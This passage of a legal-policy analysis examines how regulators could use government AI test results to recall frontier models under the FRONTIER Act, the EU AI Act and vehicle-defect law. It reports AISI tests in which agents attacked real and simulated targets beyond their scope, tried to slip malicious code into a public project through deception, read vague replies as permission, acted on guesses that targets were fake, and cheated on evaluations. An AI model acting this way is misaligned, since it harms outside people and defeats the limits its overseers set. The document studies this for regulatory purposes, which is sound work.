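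Section 8 also gives the Secretary no power to investigate. It includes no right to question employees or to demand documents, as the European Commission can under the AI Act, so an official who suspects a danger may not be able to gather the facts for a finding. This is less serious for the largest developers, because the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, and the verification body that carries it out has access to the developer's records, staff and systems. Section 8 covers every developer of a frontier model, however small, but the assessment rules apply only to those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which probably means a handful of companies.

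The duty to refer risks to the Secretary has the same gap. A verification body must refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, but only the largest developers have to hire such a body. Smaller developers must report serious incidents to the Under Secretary, also within 72 hours. The Under Secretary does not have to pass those reports to the Secretary, although both officials work in the same department. The Secretary may also decide not to act on a referral.

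Referrals would also start late. The department has 180 days to write rules for verification bodies, and the largest developers then have up to a year to hire one after the first suitable body gets its licence. Section 8 of the U.S. House bill has no delayed start, so the Secretary might have to decide on suspensions without any referrals for perhaps a year and a half. The developers' own reports would start sooner, because the department must set up channels within 180 days for reporting serious incidents and for large developers' regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

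Developers have more reason to object to the limits on court review. For up to 45 days, the only hearing is before the Secretary who issued the order or an officer the Secretary has chosen. If the order lapses and no final order follows, an ordinary court may never examine it. The bill allows constitutional challenges to section 8 and to the Secretary's authority. It is doubtful whether this covers a company that accepts the law but believes the Secretary used it as political punishment, which is what some people suspected in June.

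The case for delaying court review is that judges can't assess an unfamiliar technical danger overnight, and a mistaken injunction could let a catastrophe happen. The developer also has the hearing, the evidence and a firm end date, none of which Anthropic had. But judges often make provisional decisions in urgent cases, and the bill could have let a court lift an order that plainly lacked adequate evidence. For the first weeks, section 8 reverses the rule in US vehicle law, where the government has to persuade a judge first. Even after a final order, the court decides only whether the Secretary acted reasonably, not whether the model is dangerous.

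## Government test results as evidence for a recall

Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to support a suspension with facts but would have no power to collect them. The most likely source is a government laboratory that already tests the most capable models. CAISI does this within the Secretary's department, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) does it for the British government. Both test models to learn what they can do, not to prove a case against a developer. In 2026 AISI published several results that a regulator might well want to use, with enough detail to judge how strong they would be as evidence in a recall proceeding.

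### How the testers get access

AISI depends on developers' consent. In its list of publications, AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations". It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft that covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access. Later that year, they jointly examined OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

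Developers give AISI more access than they give customers. As a trusted partner, AISI can switch off a developer's classifiers to see what the model does without them, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

When a government tester needs a developer's agreement to access a model, the developer can negotiate what the tester may publish and what it may share with other parts of government. A tester that gave unpublished results to a regulator without permission could lose access to the developer's next model.

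By June 2026, Anthropic had worked with the US government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. The executive order of 2 June, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", gave such cooperation a common framework. It provided for voluntary 30-day access before a release and created a clearinghouse for agencies to handle software vulnerabilities together.

After the June suspension, Anthropic promised to give the government more help with testing by providing early access to safeguards as well as models, sending its own staff to work alongside the evaluators, and contributing computing power. This should improve the tests, but a judge might still question the independence of a laboratory that relies on the developer for access, staff and computers. The U.S. House of Representatives bill is stricter about private auditors. It bars the auditor and the developer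 from having a financial interest in each other.

CAISI's favourable verdict on Fable 5's old and new safeguards, which is public only through Anthropic, would be hard to use as evidence. It doesn't include how many attacks CAISI tried, how long it spent or when it tested the original safeguards. AISI has published a more useful measure, the time its staff needed to find a universal jailbreak. This rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. If CAISI had recorded a similar figure before 12 June, the department could have compared the Amazon bypass with it.

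### The July test: 10 runs out of 122

AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent must complete a task, such as finding a protected piece of data. In July 2026 it ran one challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new range with an existing one. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organizations, 19 in all by AISI's count. In the most serious case, an agent used deception to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

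AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of their test environment. It had not told them to use the internet only for that purpose, and it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. AISI accepts that its set-up partly enabled the behaviour, but adds that some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

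Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 per cent, but a sample of this size gives only a rough idea of the underlying rate. The Wilson method, a standard way of putting a confidence interval around a proportion, uses this formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed proportion, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval is 4.5 to 14.4 per cent, or between about one run in 22 and one in 7.

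AISI attributes all 19 actions to two of the seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions occurred in ten runs, so the other nine were runs of Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
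| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| *All seven* | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

An authority would recall a particular model, so it would need that model's rate. The rate for Mythos 5 looks high even at the lower end of the interval, but the data for GPT-5.6 Sol are consistent with almost any rate of lapses, from rare to common.

These intervals also assume that each run was independent, and some were not. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the actions to a single sustained line of activity by one agent. If the 122 runs were only as informative as 40 independent ones, the overall interval would widen to roughly 3 to 21 per cent.

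### The September test: Astra in a simulation

AISI then built a safer test of the same behaviour. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes 100 scenarios, each a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The scenarios were simulated, with another AI model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, inventing the replies of every network, website and person. AISI ran each scenario five times, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off.

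The test checked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out such an attack on targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. A court would want to know whether these figures count only completed attacks or all attempts. Help Net Security describes the attacks as completed, but Souly and colleagues seem to count every attempt to deliver malicious code, including those the simulated maintainer blocked.

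AISI generated the scenarios with guidance on what was likely to provoke the behaviour, so the 29.2 per cent is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this for a customer. A regulator can learn more from comparing Astra with Sol than from either figure alone, because both models were tested with the same kind of provocation.

AISI took the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of scope in early testing and added one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The number of runs with an attack fell from 26 out of 50 to 4 out of 49. In a recall proceeding, OpenAI could argue that clearer instructions are a sufficient remedy. The authority could reply that in four runs Astra still attacked targets that its instructions had plainly ruled out.

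In the same ten scenarios, before AISI added the sentence, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. It always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated this as approval. Many companies run agents so that nobody has to watch them, which would weaken any argument from OpenAI that a human supervisor would have answered no.

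Souly and colleagues consider *simulation awareness* the main limitation. If Astra recognized that its surroundings were fake, it may have behaved differently than it would in real work, either better because it suspected a test or worse because it thought nobody could get hurt. Astra often discussed whether its targets were real, and sometimes justified an attack on the grounds that the target was fake. But it also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. Some of its doubts were mistaken. For example, it declared a string of characters fake because it thought the string was one character too short, when the length was correct.

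The July test gives the simulation some support. Sol went out of scope in 2.9 per cent of the July runs, which were on the live internet. It launched a supply-chain attack in 6.3 per cent of simulated runs, a figure well within the wide interval around the July result. The tests differed too much for this to be a proper check, and as far as the published results show, neither Astra model was tested in July.

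OpenAI also has evidence that favours Astra. Its own test measures whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. When it released the model, OpenAI reported that, without the safeguards used in production, Sol went beyond authorized targets in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none, the reverse of AISI's ranking. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra drew 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol.

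Both sets of results may be accurate. AISI searched for situations in which Astra behaves badly, while OpenAI's coding tasks resemble the work its staff give the model. In a recall proceeding, the two sides would argue mostly about which situations matter. A law that sets a failure rate without specifying which tasks the authority must use to measure it would not settle that argument.

### The December test: a hardened network

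On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network, which had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

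This is strong evidence of what the two Astra models can do, but the conditions helped them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats: the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and some Windows protections were disabled. An error in the network's set-up also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization today.

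AISI thinks better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could also improve the results, which it treats as a minimum.

### What an authority could prove

Each of the three tests supports a useful finding, but none would be enough for a recall by itself.

| Test | What it supports | What the authority would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| July | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can take harmful, unsanctioned action against real targets | They do so under the safeguards and instructions that customers use |
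| September | GPT-6 Astra is more prone than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack out-of-scope targets in these scenarios | It would do so in real work, with its classifiers on |
| December | Both Astra models can break into a well-defended network without human help | Attackers could get past the safeguards and use this ability against a live organization |

The main gap is between the model AISI tested and the product people use. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the released version had stricter safeguards against high-risk requests, TRT Haber reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI says that nobody can buy the July models in the configurations it tested. The gap is probably smaller for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5, because Mythos 5 has lighter safeguards.

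Test results from a model without safeguards support some orders better than others. They are directly relevant to an order requiring the developer to protect the weights from theft, because a thief would not have to use the developer's classifiers. They are also good grounds for requiring a developer to keep a classifier switched on. They are much weaker evidence on whether the public should lose access to a product whose classifiers work.

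An authority would also have to answer the developer's argument that the test caused the behaviour. Judge Leventhal's reply to GM in the wheels case, that a maker must allow for foreseeable abuse, would help the authority. Vague instructions, open internet access and a task that is too hard are foreseeable in ordinary use of an AI agent. But a customer is much less likely to have the developer's classifiers switched off, unless the developer has agreed to it.

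### What would make a test report usable

AISI is open about the limits of its reports, which makes them good research. A legal record would need some other features, and the testers would have to plan most of them before the first run.

An authority that restricts a model because of test results has to fix in advance both the threshold and the way it will group the runs. Suppose a law allowed restrictions if tests showed, at the lower end of a 95 per cent interval, that a model takes seriously harmful action in more than 5 per cent of runs. The lower end is 4.5 per cent for the July test as a whole, just short of the threshold, but 11.4 per cent for Mythos 5 alone. An authority that chose between the two calculations after seeing the results could get whichever answer it wanted. In the September test, AISI worked out the stages of an attack only afterwards, by reading transcripts. This is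 sensible in exploratory research, but a developer could object that AISI had chosen the stages to fit the data.

Developers already set thresholds in advance for their own purposes. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety framework. OpenAI wrote the definition, judged the evidence and decided on the response, which was stronger safeguards. A government can't simply adopt such a threshold, but it can cite one when a developer claims that nobody could have defined the danger beforehand.

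Developers update hosted models often, so a published score applies only to the version tested on a certain date. A test report should therefore identify the exact weights, for example with a digital fingerprint, and list every safeguard and whether it was on. Ideally, the tester should run every test twice, once with the safeguards off and once with the model as customers get it, to show how much the safeguards contribute. If the released version differs from the tested one, the developer should have to explain how, since only the developer has that information.

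Another laboratory could try to reproduce the rate that AISI found, but not the individual runs. Souly and colleagues published several important settings, including a limit of 200 turns per run, and five randomly chosen examples of how a scenario begins. But AISI used an internal version of its simulation software, and Claude Opus 5 generated the simulated surroundings during each run, so no two runs would be the same. CAISI would be an obvious choice to repeat the test, since it and AISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

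AISI could not publish all its scenarios, because a developer could then train the next model to pass them, but it could keep some sealed for the second laboratory. The method also has to specify how much computing power agents get in each run. AISI has found that giving agents more computing power changes their measured ability, so two honest laboratories could disagree just because one used more.

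Someone also has to read the transcripts, because a high score might mean that a model is good at hacking or only that it found a way around the task. AISI found in July that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking evaluations, including Sol in 12.6 per cent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI had AI models grade the September runs, using prompts that its researchers refined, with human checks. If the authority relied on those grades, the developer should be able to test the grader too.

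In a recall proceeding, the developer should have a right to see the evidence, including the test transcripts, and to answer it. In June, Anthropic had only a verbal account of the jailbreak. The July test is a better example, because OpenAI published a reply. It pointed out that AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, and AISI accepts that this may have contributed. Anthropic planned its own analysis of the Mythos 5 transcripts.

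Government testers and developers both make mistakes that the other may catch. AISI misconfigured the network in December, and OpenAI had to correct some of Astra's published health scores because it had misconfigured an evaluation. If the danger is urgent, an authority may have to issue an order before the developer has finished checking the results, but the order should expire unless the check confirms them.

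*A procedure for classified parts.* The NCSC, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the design of Zero Energy, and national security agencies take part in the American programme. Parts of a report could show attackers how to use a model or reveal what an agency knows about them. Other parts may contain the developer's trade secrets, which are a separate problem. The FRONTIER Act would have the department write rules for protecting trade secrets in assessment reports.

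The authority could give the developer an unclassified summary that states which version it tested, what the model did, how often, and with which safeguards. A lawyer with a security clearance could examine the rest of the evidence on the developer's behalf. If the authority can't provide such a summary, it should be able to use the test to support only a short provisional order. Otherwise the developer would be in much the same position as Anthropic in June.

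### The EU evaluation and the FRONTIER Act assessment

An evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act or an assessment under the FRONTIER Act could produce this kind of evidence.

| | Article 92 evaluation | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The AI Office or outside experts it appoints | Private verifiers for the largest developers; the Commerce Department for a final order |
| Access | Compulsory, including weights and source code | Verifiers can see the developer's records, staff and systems; section 8 gives the Secretary no access of its own |
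| What the test is for | Checking compliance or investigating systemic risk | For verifiers, whether expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk; for the Secretary, whether the risk is imminent and catastrophic |
| Who sets the methods | The Commission | For verifiers, a plan that the department approves with the licence; for a final order, the department |

Article 92 is better for gathering evidence because the developer can't refuse or choose which version to hand over. The Commission can make the developer switch off its logs, which protects the test but can leave the developer with no record to compare with the Commission's. The Commission should therefore disclose its transcripts after the tests and before it demands a recall.

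The American bill gives the developer better access to evidence by letting the developer see everything the Secretary relied on. Its weakness is that a final order needs no technical assessment until the department has published methods, so a department that wants more discretion has a reason not to publish any.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill places useful safeguards on the private verifiers. A verifier applying for a licence must explain its benchmarks and methods, and how it will keep them up to date. The department must revoke the licence if technology makes those methods obsolete, or if models the verifier approved turn out to be inadequately protected and the verifier had not warned of the problem. But the developer chooses the risk thresholds in its own safety framework, subject to minimum rules from the department, so a verifier may check a model carefully against a weak standard.

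The bill also treats some test results differently from events in use. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. The definition excludes deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it, so developers don't have to file a report every time a stress test produces deception. The exclusion doesn't stop the Secretary from using such a result under section 8, but the Secretary might never learn of it.

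### Would developers stop cooperating?

If a test can lead to a recall, a developer has good reason to refuse it. AISI could run the September test as it did only because OpenAI gave it Astra's full chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it acts) and a version of the model without cyber classifiers. A company's lawyers would hold both back from a potential opponent. A developer could also hand over the model a day before release or insist that the laboratory keep the results confidential. The government would then know less about the most dangerous models than it does now.

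Developers benefit from testing. AISI finds holes in their safeguards before attackers do, and a company that wants government customers needs good relations with government testers. Anthropic offered the government more access after the June order, even though its earlier cooperation had not protected it. The offer is limited evidence that developers value testing, because Anthropic made it on the day the government lifted the controls, while it was still asking for wider access to Mythos 5.

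Compulsory access answers the objection more directly, because a developer that must give the EU's AI Office its weights can't protect itself by refusing access. But a developer can comply without volunteering information, and evaluators learn a lot from engineers who tell them where to look.

The best solution is probably to keep voluntary research separate from formal evidence. AISI or CAISI could report a worrying result to the authority as a reason to investigate, much as the EU's scientific panel can send an alert. Before ordering a recall, the authority would have to run its own compulsory test, with a threshold fixed in advance and a right of reply for the developer. Developers would still run some risk by cooperating, since a bad result could start an investigation, but an exploratory experiment alone could not justify a recall. Because formal testing takes time, the authority would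 also need the power to issue a short-term emergency order for dangers that can't wait.

### Could a passed test become a shield?

Developers might instead be too keen on testing, because a company whose model had passed could tell a regulator, a court or an injured customer that the government had found it safe. Anthropic has already publicly quoted CAISI's favourable opinion of Fable 5's safeguards.

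Passing a government test should carry some weight against a recall. If CAISI attacked a model's safeguards for weeks and found no serious weakness, an authority that wants to recall the model a few days later should have to explain what has changed. Developers would have little reason to prepare for the tests if the results could only count against them.

But a pass proves much less than a failure. In the July test, the five other models had no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs. Even if they all behaved alike and every run was independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 7 per cent. Souly and colleagues say they are very unlikely to have discovered every relevant kind of bad behaviour, since they looked for only one. OpenAI made a similar admission about its own favourable results six days after it released Astra, when it added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)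 that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

A pass can also go out of date quickly. AISI expected Zero Energy to hold for much longer, and a result for GPT-5.6 Sol would not have shown how easily its successors would get through. A pass can also become outdated when the model's weights haven't changed, if the developer connects the model to new tools or someone discovers a new jailbreak.

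A law on AI models could limit the protection a developer gets from passing a government test, as EU product safety law limits the presumption of safety for products that meet a standard. A pass would apply only to the version, safeguards and hazards listed in the test report, and would expire if any of them changed significantly. If the model later proved dangerous, the pass could also reduce the developer's fine, because the company had taken reasonable care. It should not prevent a restriction on the model, since a careful developer's model can still hurt people.

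## How the tests handle capability, rarity and context

The same test report could lead to a recall under one law and no action under another, because the laws differ on which facts justify an order. This comparison assumes that all of them apply to general-purpose AI models. In reality, the AI Act is the only one in force with specific powers over such models, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

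| Question | US vehicle defect | EU serious risk | AI Act, Article 93 | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the authority judge? | The vehicle or a part, including software | The product as people use it | The model, perhaps with its safeguards | The developer's work with the model, including how it stores and deploys it |
| Under what use? | Normal operation, including ordinary abuse | Normal and foreseeable use, with misuse weighted by its probability | Not stated | Any foreseeable use, including deliberate weapon-making |
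| Against what comparison? | Similar vehicles, mainly when no part has broken | A safer alternative is no ground for action | Not stated | Public sources other than AI models |
| How likely and how severe? | A significant number of failures and an unreasonable risk, even without injuries | For a fatal harm, more than 1 in 10,000 over the product's lifetime | No threshold for a recall | A "material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
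| Who must prove it? | The government, in court, before the maker has to comply | The authority, but the company must comply while it challenges the order | The Commission, with a challenge afterwards | The Secretary, at a hearing after the provisional order takes effect |
| By what evidence? | Tests, investigations, failure records or anything else relevant | A risk assessment that combines tests and estimates | An evaluation for mitigation measures, nothing specific for a recall | "Adequate evidence", plus a technical assessment once the department has published methods |

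The U.S. House of Representatives bill is unusual in covering a developer's storage of a model. Under its wording, a company whose hosted product is safe could still create a catastrophic risk by securing the model's weights poorly.

Three hypothetical hazards show how much the tests differ in practice:

- *The biology assistant.* A hosted model knows enough to guide a trained biologist through making a dangerous virus. Its refusals and classifier block such requests, but an outside researcher has just found a universal jailbreak. Nobody has yet used it to cause harm.
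- *The cloud agent.* An agent manages servers for business customers. In one run in 50,000 it exceeds its authority, for example by using a password it came across to finish a task. One such lapse in 1,000 does serious damage, costing about $20 million.
- *The companion app.* A general-purpose model is a little too ready to agree with its users. A start-up builds a companion app on it and instructs the model always to take the user's side. Most users enjoy this. But the app also confirms the delusions of a few users with psychosis, and one of them attacks his brother.

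### The biology assistant under each test

Under US vehicle law, the government would struggle to call the model's knowledge of viruses a defect, because nothing has failed. It would do better to treat the classifier as the faulty part, much as NHTSA objected to Tesla's weak checks on drivers' attention. The developer would reply that making a biological weapon is gross abuse, but it could hardly call that abuse unforeseeable when it installed the classifier to stop it.

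The EU's method requires a harm scenario. Suppose there is a 1 in 2 chance that a capable person seriously tries to make the virus during the model's lifetime, a 1 in 10 chance that this person gets past the safeguards, and a 1 in 50 chance that the model's help then leads to a fatal attack. The overall probability is 1 in 1,000, which makes the risk serious. This calculation treats the model as one product. If each of its 100 million users has a separate product, the probability per product falls to 1 in 100 billion and the risk is low.

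Switching between these two counts moves the result from one end of the scale to the other. The first count makes more sense for a hosted model, because all users depend on the same weights and a single order can switch the model off for everyone.

The hazard fits the AI Act's definition of systemic risk almost exactly. If an evaluation raised serious concern, the Commission could ask for a better classifier. It would find a recall harder to justify, at least while the developer could still repair the safeguards.

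Section 8 would also apply if the model's help isn't publicly available and the Secretary considers the risk to be material. The 1 in 1,000 figure includes attacks that kill only one person, so the chance of an attack large enough for section 8 is smaller.

### Can a model that works as intended be defective?

In ordinary language a defect is something that has gone wrong, and a model that explains virology correctly has done what its developer trained it to do. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) illustrates where the opposite view leads with a hypothetical model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal the money. He finds it implausible that the developer should be liable just because it released a model that made the theft possible. A recall on that ground would be even stranger, since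 every other student would lose access to the model too.

Some courts have taken a similar view of dangerous goods. In 1998 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against a fertilizer maker after someone had turned its product into a weapon, because the person suing couldn't show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan argues that the court should have considered the injured person's expectations, not the farmer's. His criticism applies even more strongly to recalls, because a recall authority acts for the public, and a buyer may well be happy with a model that never refuses a request.

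The best argument for calling such a model defective is that its safeguards are part of the product. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, has drafted template bills for US states on this basis. Under its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a court deciding whether a model is defective would consider whether its refusals and filters were "reasonably robust" against foreseeable jailbreaks, how the developer tested it before release, and whether a person could realistically have stopped it in time. The biology assistant could then be defective because of its classifier even if its biology is accurate.

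This argument fails in one important case, when skilled attackers can get past every known safeguard. If the developer has installed the best ones available, its safeguards meet any reasonable standard, but the model is still dangerous. Ramakrishnan would call it a dangerous model without a defect, and would ask whether the developer took enough care in deciding who got access. That question suits a lawsuit about past conduct, but a recall authority has to decide whether the model can stay online, so it needs a test based on risk. Although a classifier that doesn't do its job can be called defective, the word doesn't fit a capability that no classifier can contain.

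### Capability alone or capability with weak safeguards

A legislature could make the dangerous capability itself the trigger. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill from July 2026, seems to come close. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that "could cause catastrophic harm", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Read literally, that phrase covers a model whose safeguards have never failed.

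A capability trigger is relatively easy to apply, because testers can switch off the safeguards and measure what the model can do. The result also stays relevant if someone steals the weights. But capabilities don't have clear boundaries. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself with one that can find flaws in sophisticated code and one that can find flaws only in simple code. The three differ in how much harm they are likely to cause, and he sees no deeper distinction that a law could use to set a threshold.

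Capability is a good reason to require tests and safeguards but, by itself, a poor reason to withdraw a model, because a capability trigger would also remove models whose safeguards work. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models by what they could do, so that precautions begin before anyone has confirmed a danger. But under their proposal, a risk assessment determines whether the developer may release the model freely, only with safeguards, or not at all, and the developer repeats the assessment when significant new information appears.

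A recall trigger that requires both a dangerous capability and inadequate safeguards suits the biology assistant better. The recall order would end once the developer had repaired the classifier. More dangerous capabilities need stronger safeguards. A filter that misses one request in a hundred may be adequate for insults but far too weak for weapons.

A recall law should also have the authority judge the whole service, including the staff who run it, rather than the model alone. Ramakrishnan describes one developer that uses a separate AI model to watch all its products for misuse, and another whose employees review suspicious activity. If the employees miss an attack, it makes little sense to call the model defective, and the separate monitor may not legally be part of the product.

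For openly released weights, the combined trigger is almost the same as a capability trigger. Users can remove the refusals with further training and run the model without the classifier, so the authority cannot be sure that any safeguard it assesses will remain in place.

### The argument about marginal risk

Another possible trigger is marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond other available tools. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere within minutes, a recall that takes the model offline hurts its legitimate users without making anyone safer.

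Ramakrishnan argues that once many models can help with cyberattacks, releasing another one, even openly, might help defenders more than attackers. A law that ignores this benefit would become less attractive as such models spread. He adds that nobody yet knows how AI will change the balance between attack and defence.

Several models can be dangerous together even though none of them adds risk beyond what the others already pose. Suppose five companies each offer a hosted model that can teach the same attack. If an authority removes one, attackers use the other four. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing, so an authority that examined the models one at a time would never act, even though an order against all five would remove the danger.

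The four laws treat this problem differently:

- *US vehicle law* could let all five models escape, since GM won the X-car case largely because its cars performed as well as others.
- *EU product safety law* doesn't treat an equally dangerous rival as a defence. The European Commission didn't subtract the risk of an unprotected socket from that of the faulty protector.
- *The AI Act* has no rule on the subject. A developer could still raise marginal risk through proportionality, because a recall that leaves the danger unchanged hardly serves its purpose.
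- *The FRONTIER Act* leaves other AI models out of the baseline. A model can also "materially contribute" to the harm even if another would have given the same help, so the bill would cover all five companies.

The FRONTIER Act deals best with the five companies, but its rule can also produce an order to switch off a hosted model when people have already downloaded an open one with the same ability, which may achieve very little. A better baseline would include whatever the authority cannot remove, such as textbooks and weights already in circulation, and exclude hosted models that it could restrict at the same time. The authority would then have to act against all comparable hosted models or explain why it had chosen only one.

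### Dropping proof of defect

The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, does not require a defect. The developer of a frontier model would have to pay for catastrophic harm the model caused, however careful the developer had been. Harm is catastrophic if it includes at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness for at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage are totaled over twelve months, so they don't have to come from a single incident.

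The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives two reasons for holding developers liable without proof of a defect. Victims cannot prove a defect when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory, and the law already imposes this kind of liability on activities such as blasting because they stay dangerous even when people take care.

Ramakrishnan opposes such strict liability, even for the most dangerous capabilities. A developer pays for the harm its model causes but receives only part of the benefit, so it may withhold useful functions. For example, if it had to pay whenever someone used information about medicine doses for self-harm, it would probably make the model refuse to discuss doses far too often. Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally not applied the rule for blasting to companies that merely sell dangerous goods.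 In gun cases, they have attributed the danger to improper use rather than to the sale. A legislature could change this, and the Institute's bill would do so expressly.

The Institute's approach has a more basic limitation for recalls. The bill can drop proof of defect because the harm has already happened and the size of that harm limits which cases qualify. A recall authority often acts before any harm occurs. Even if it didn't have to prove a defect or an injury, it would have to show sufficient risk, which again raises the question of how likely the harm must be. A wrongful recall also takes the model away from everyone, while a developer wrongly made to pay damages can keep offering it.

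The Institute's product liability bill offers a more useful answer to the evidence problem. It would make developers keep records of tests, model behaviour and incidents for at least six years. If a developer failed to produce the relevant records, a court could draw conclusions against it. Judge Leventhal made a similar demand of GM. A recall law could adopt the same rule, and the authority would still have to prove that the model was dangerous.

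### Rare failures at a large scale

Even good records are hard to interpret when failures are rare. Suppose a model handles a billion requests a day and gives a seriously harmful answer to one in ten million. It would give about 100 such answers a day, or 36,500 a year.

Tests that find no failures put only an upper limit on the failure rate. If each request fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. A tester who sees no failures in *n* tests can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

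| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,333 | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

The last column shows the highest number of failures that is plausible given the test results. The true number may be much lower, or even zero. But the calculation assumes that the test requests resemble what people actually ask the model. If attackers look for unusual prompts, or customers use the model in ways the testers didn't anticipate, the actual failure rate could exceed the limit even after 30 million clean tests.

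Suppose customers start 10 million runs of the cloud agent a day. It would then exceed its authority about 200 times a day and do serious damage once every five days, or 73 times a year. At $20 million per incident, losses would be about $1.5 billion a year.

Judge Leventhal's definition of a defect easily covers the agent, because its lapses occur in normal operation and there are thousands of them. But vehicle law is about accidents, deaths and injuries, so the government could show a defect and still lose if the agent destroyed only data. The government's case would be strong if the same agent ran hospital equipment.

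Under EU product safety law, the result again depends on what counts as one product. A customer that starts 10,000 runs over the product's lifetime has a 1 in 5,000 chance of serious damage. That risk is serious at severity level 4 but only high at level 3. If the authority counts the whole service as one product, damage is almost certain and the risk is serious from level 2 upwards.

Under the AI Act, the Commission could use the rules for AI systems to demand tighter permissions. It would have to explain why tighter permissions weren't enough before it recalled the model.

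Section 8 wouldn't apply because each incident costs only $20 million, even though the agent causes more than $1 billion of damage in a year. But the Institute's catastrophic harm bill would add up the year's losses, if they count as property damage.

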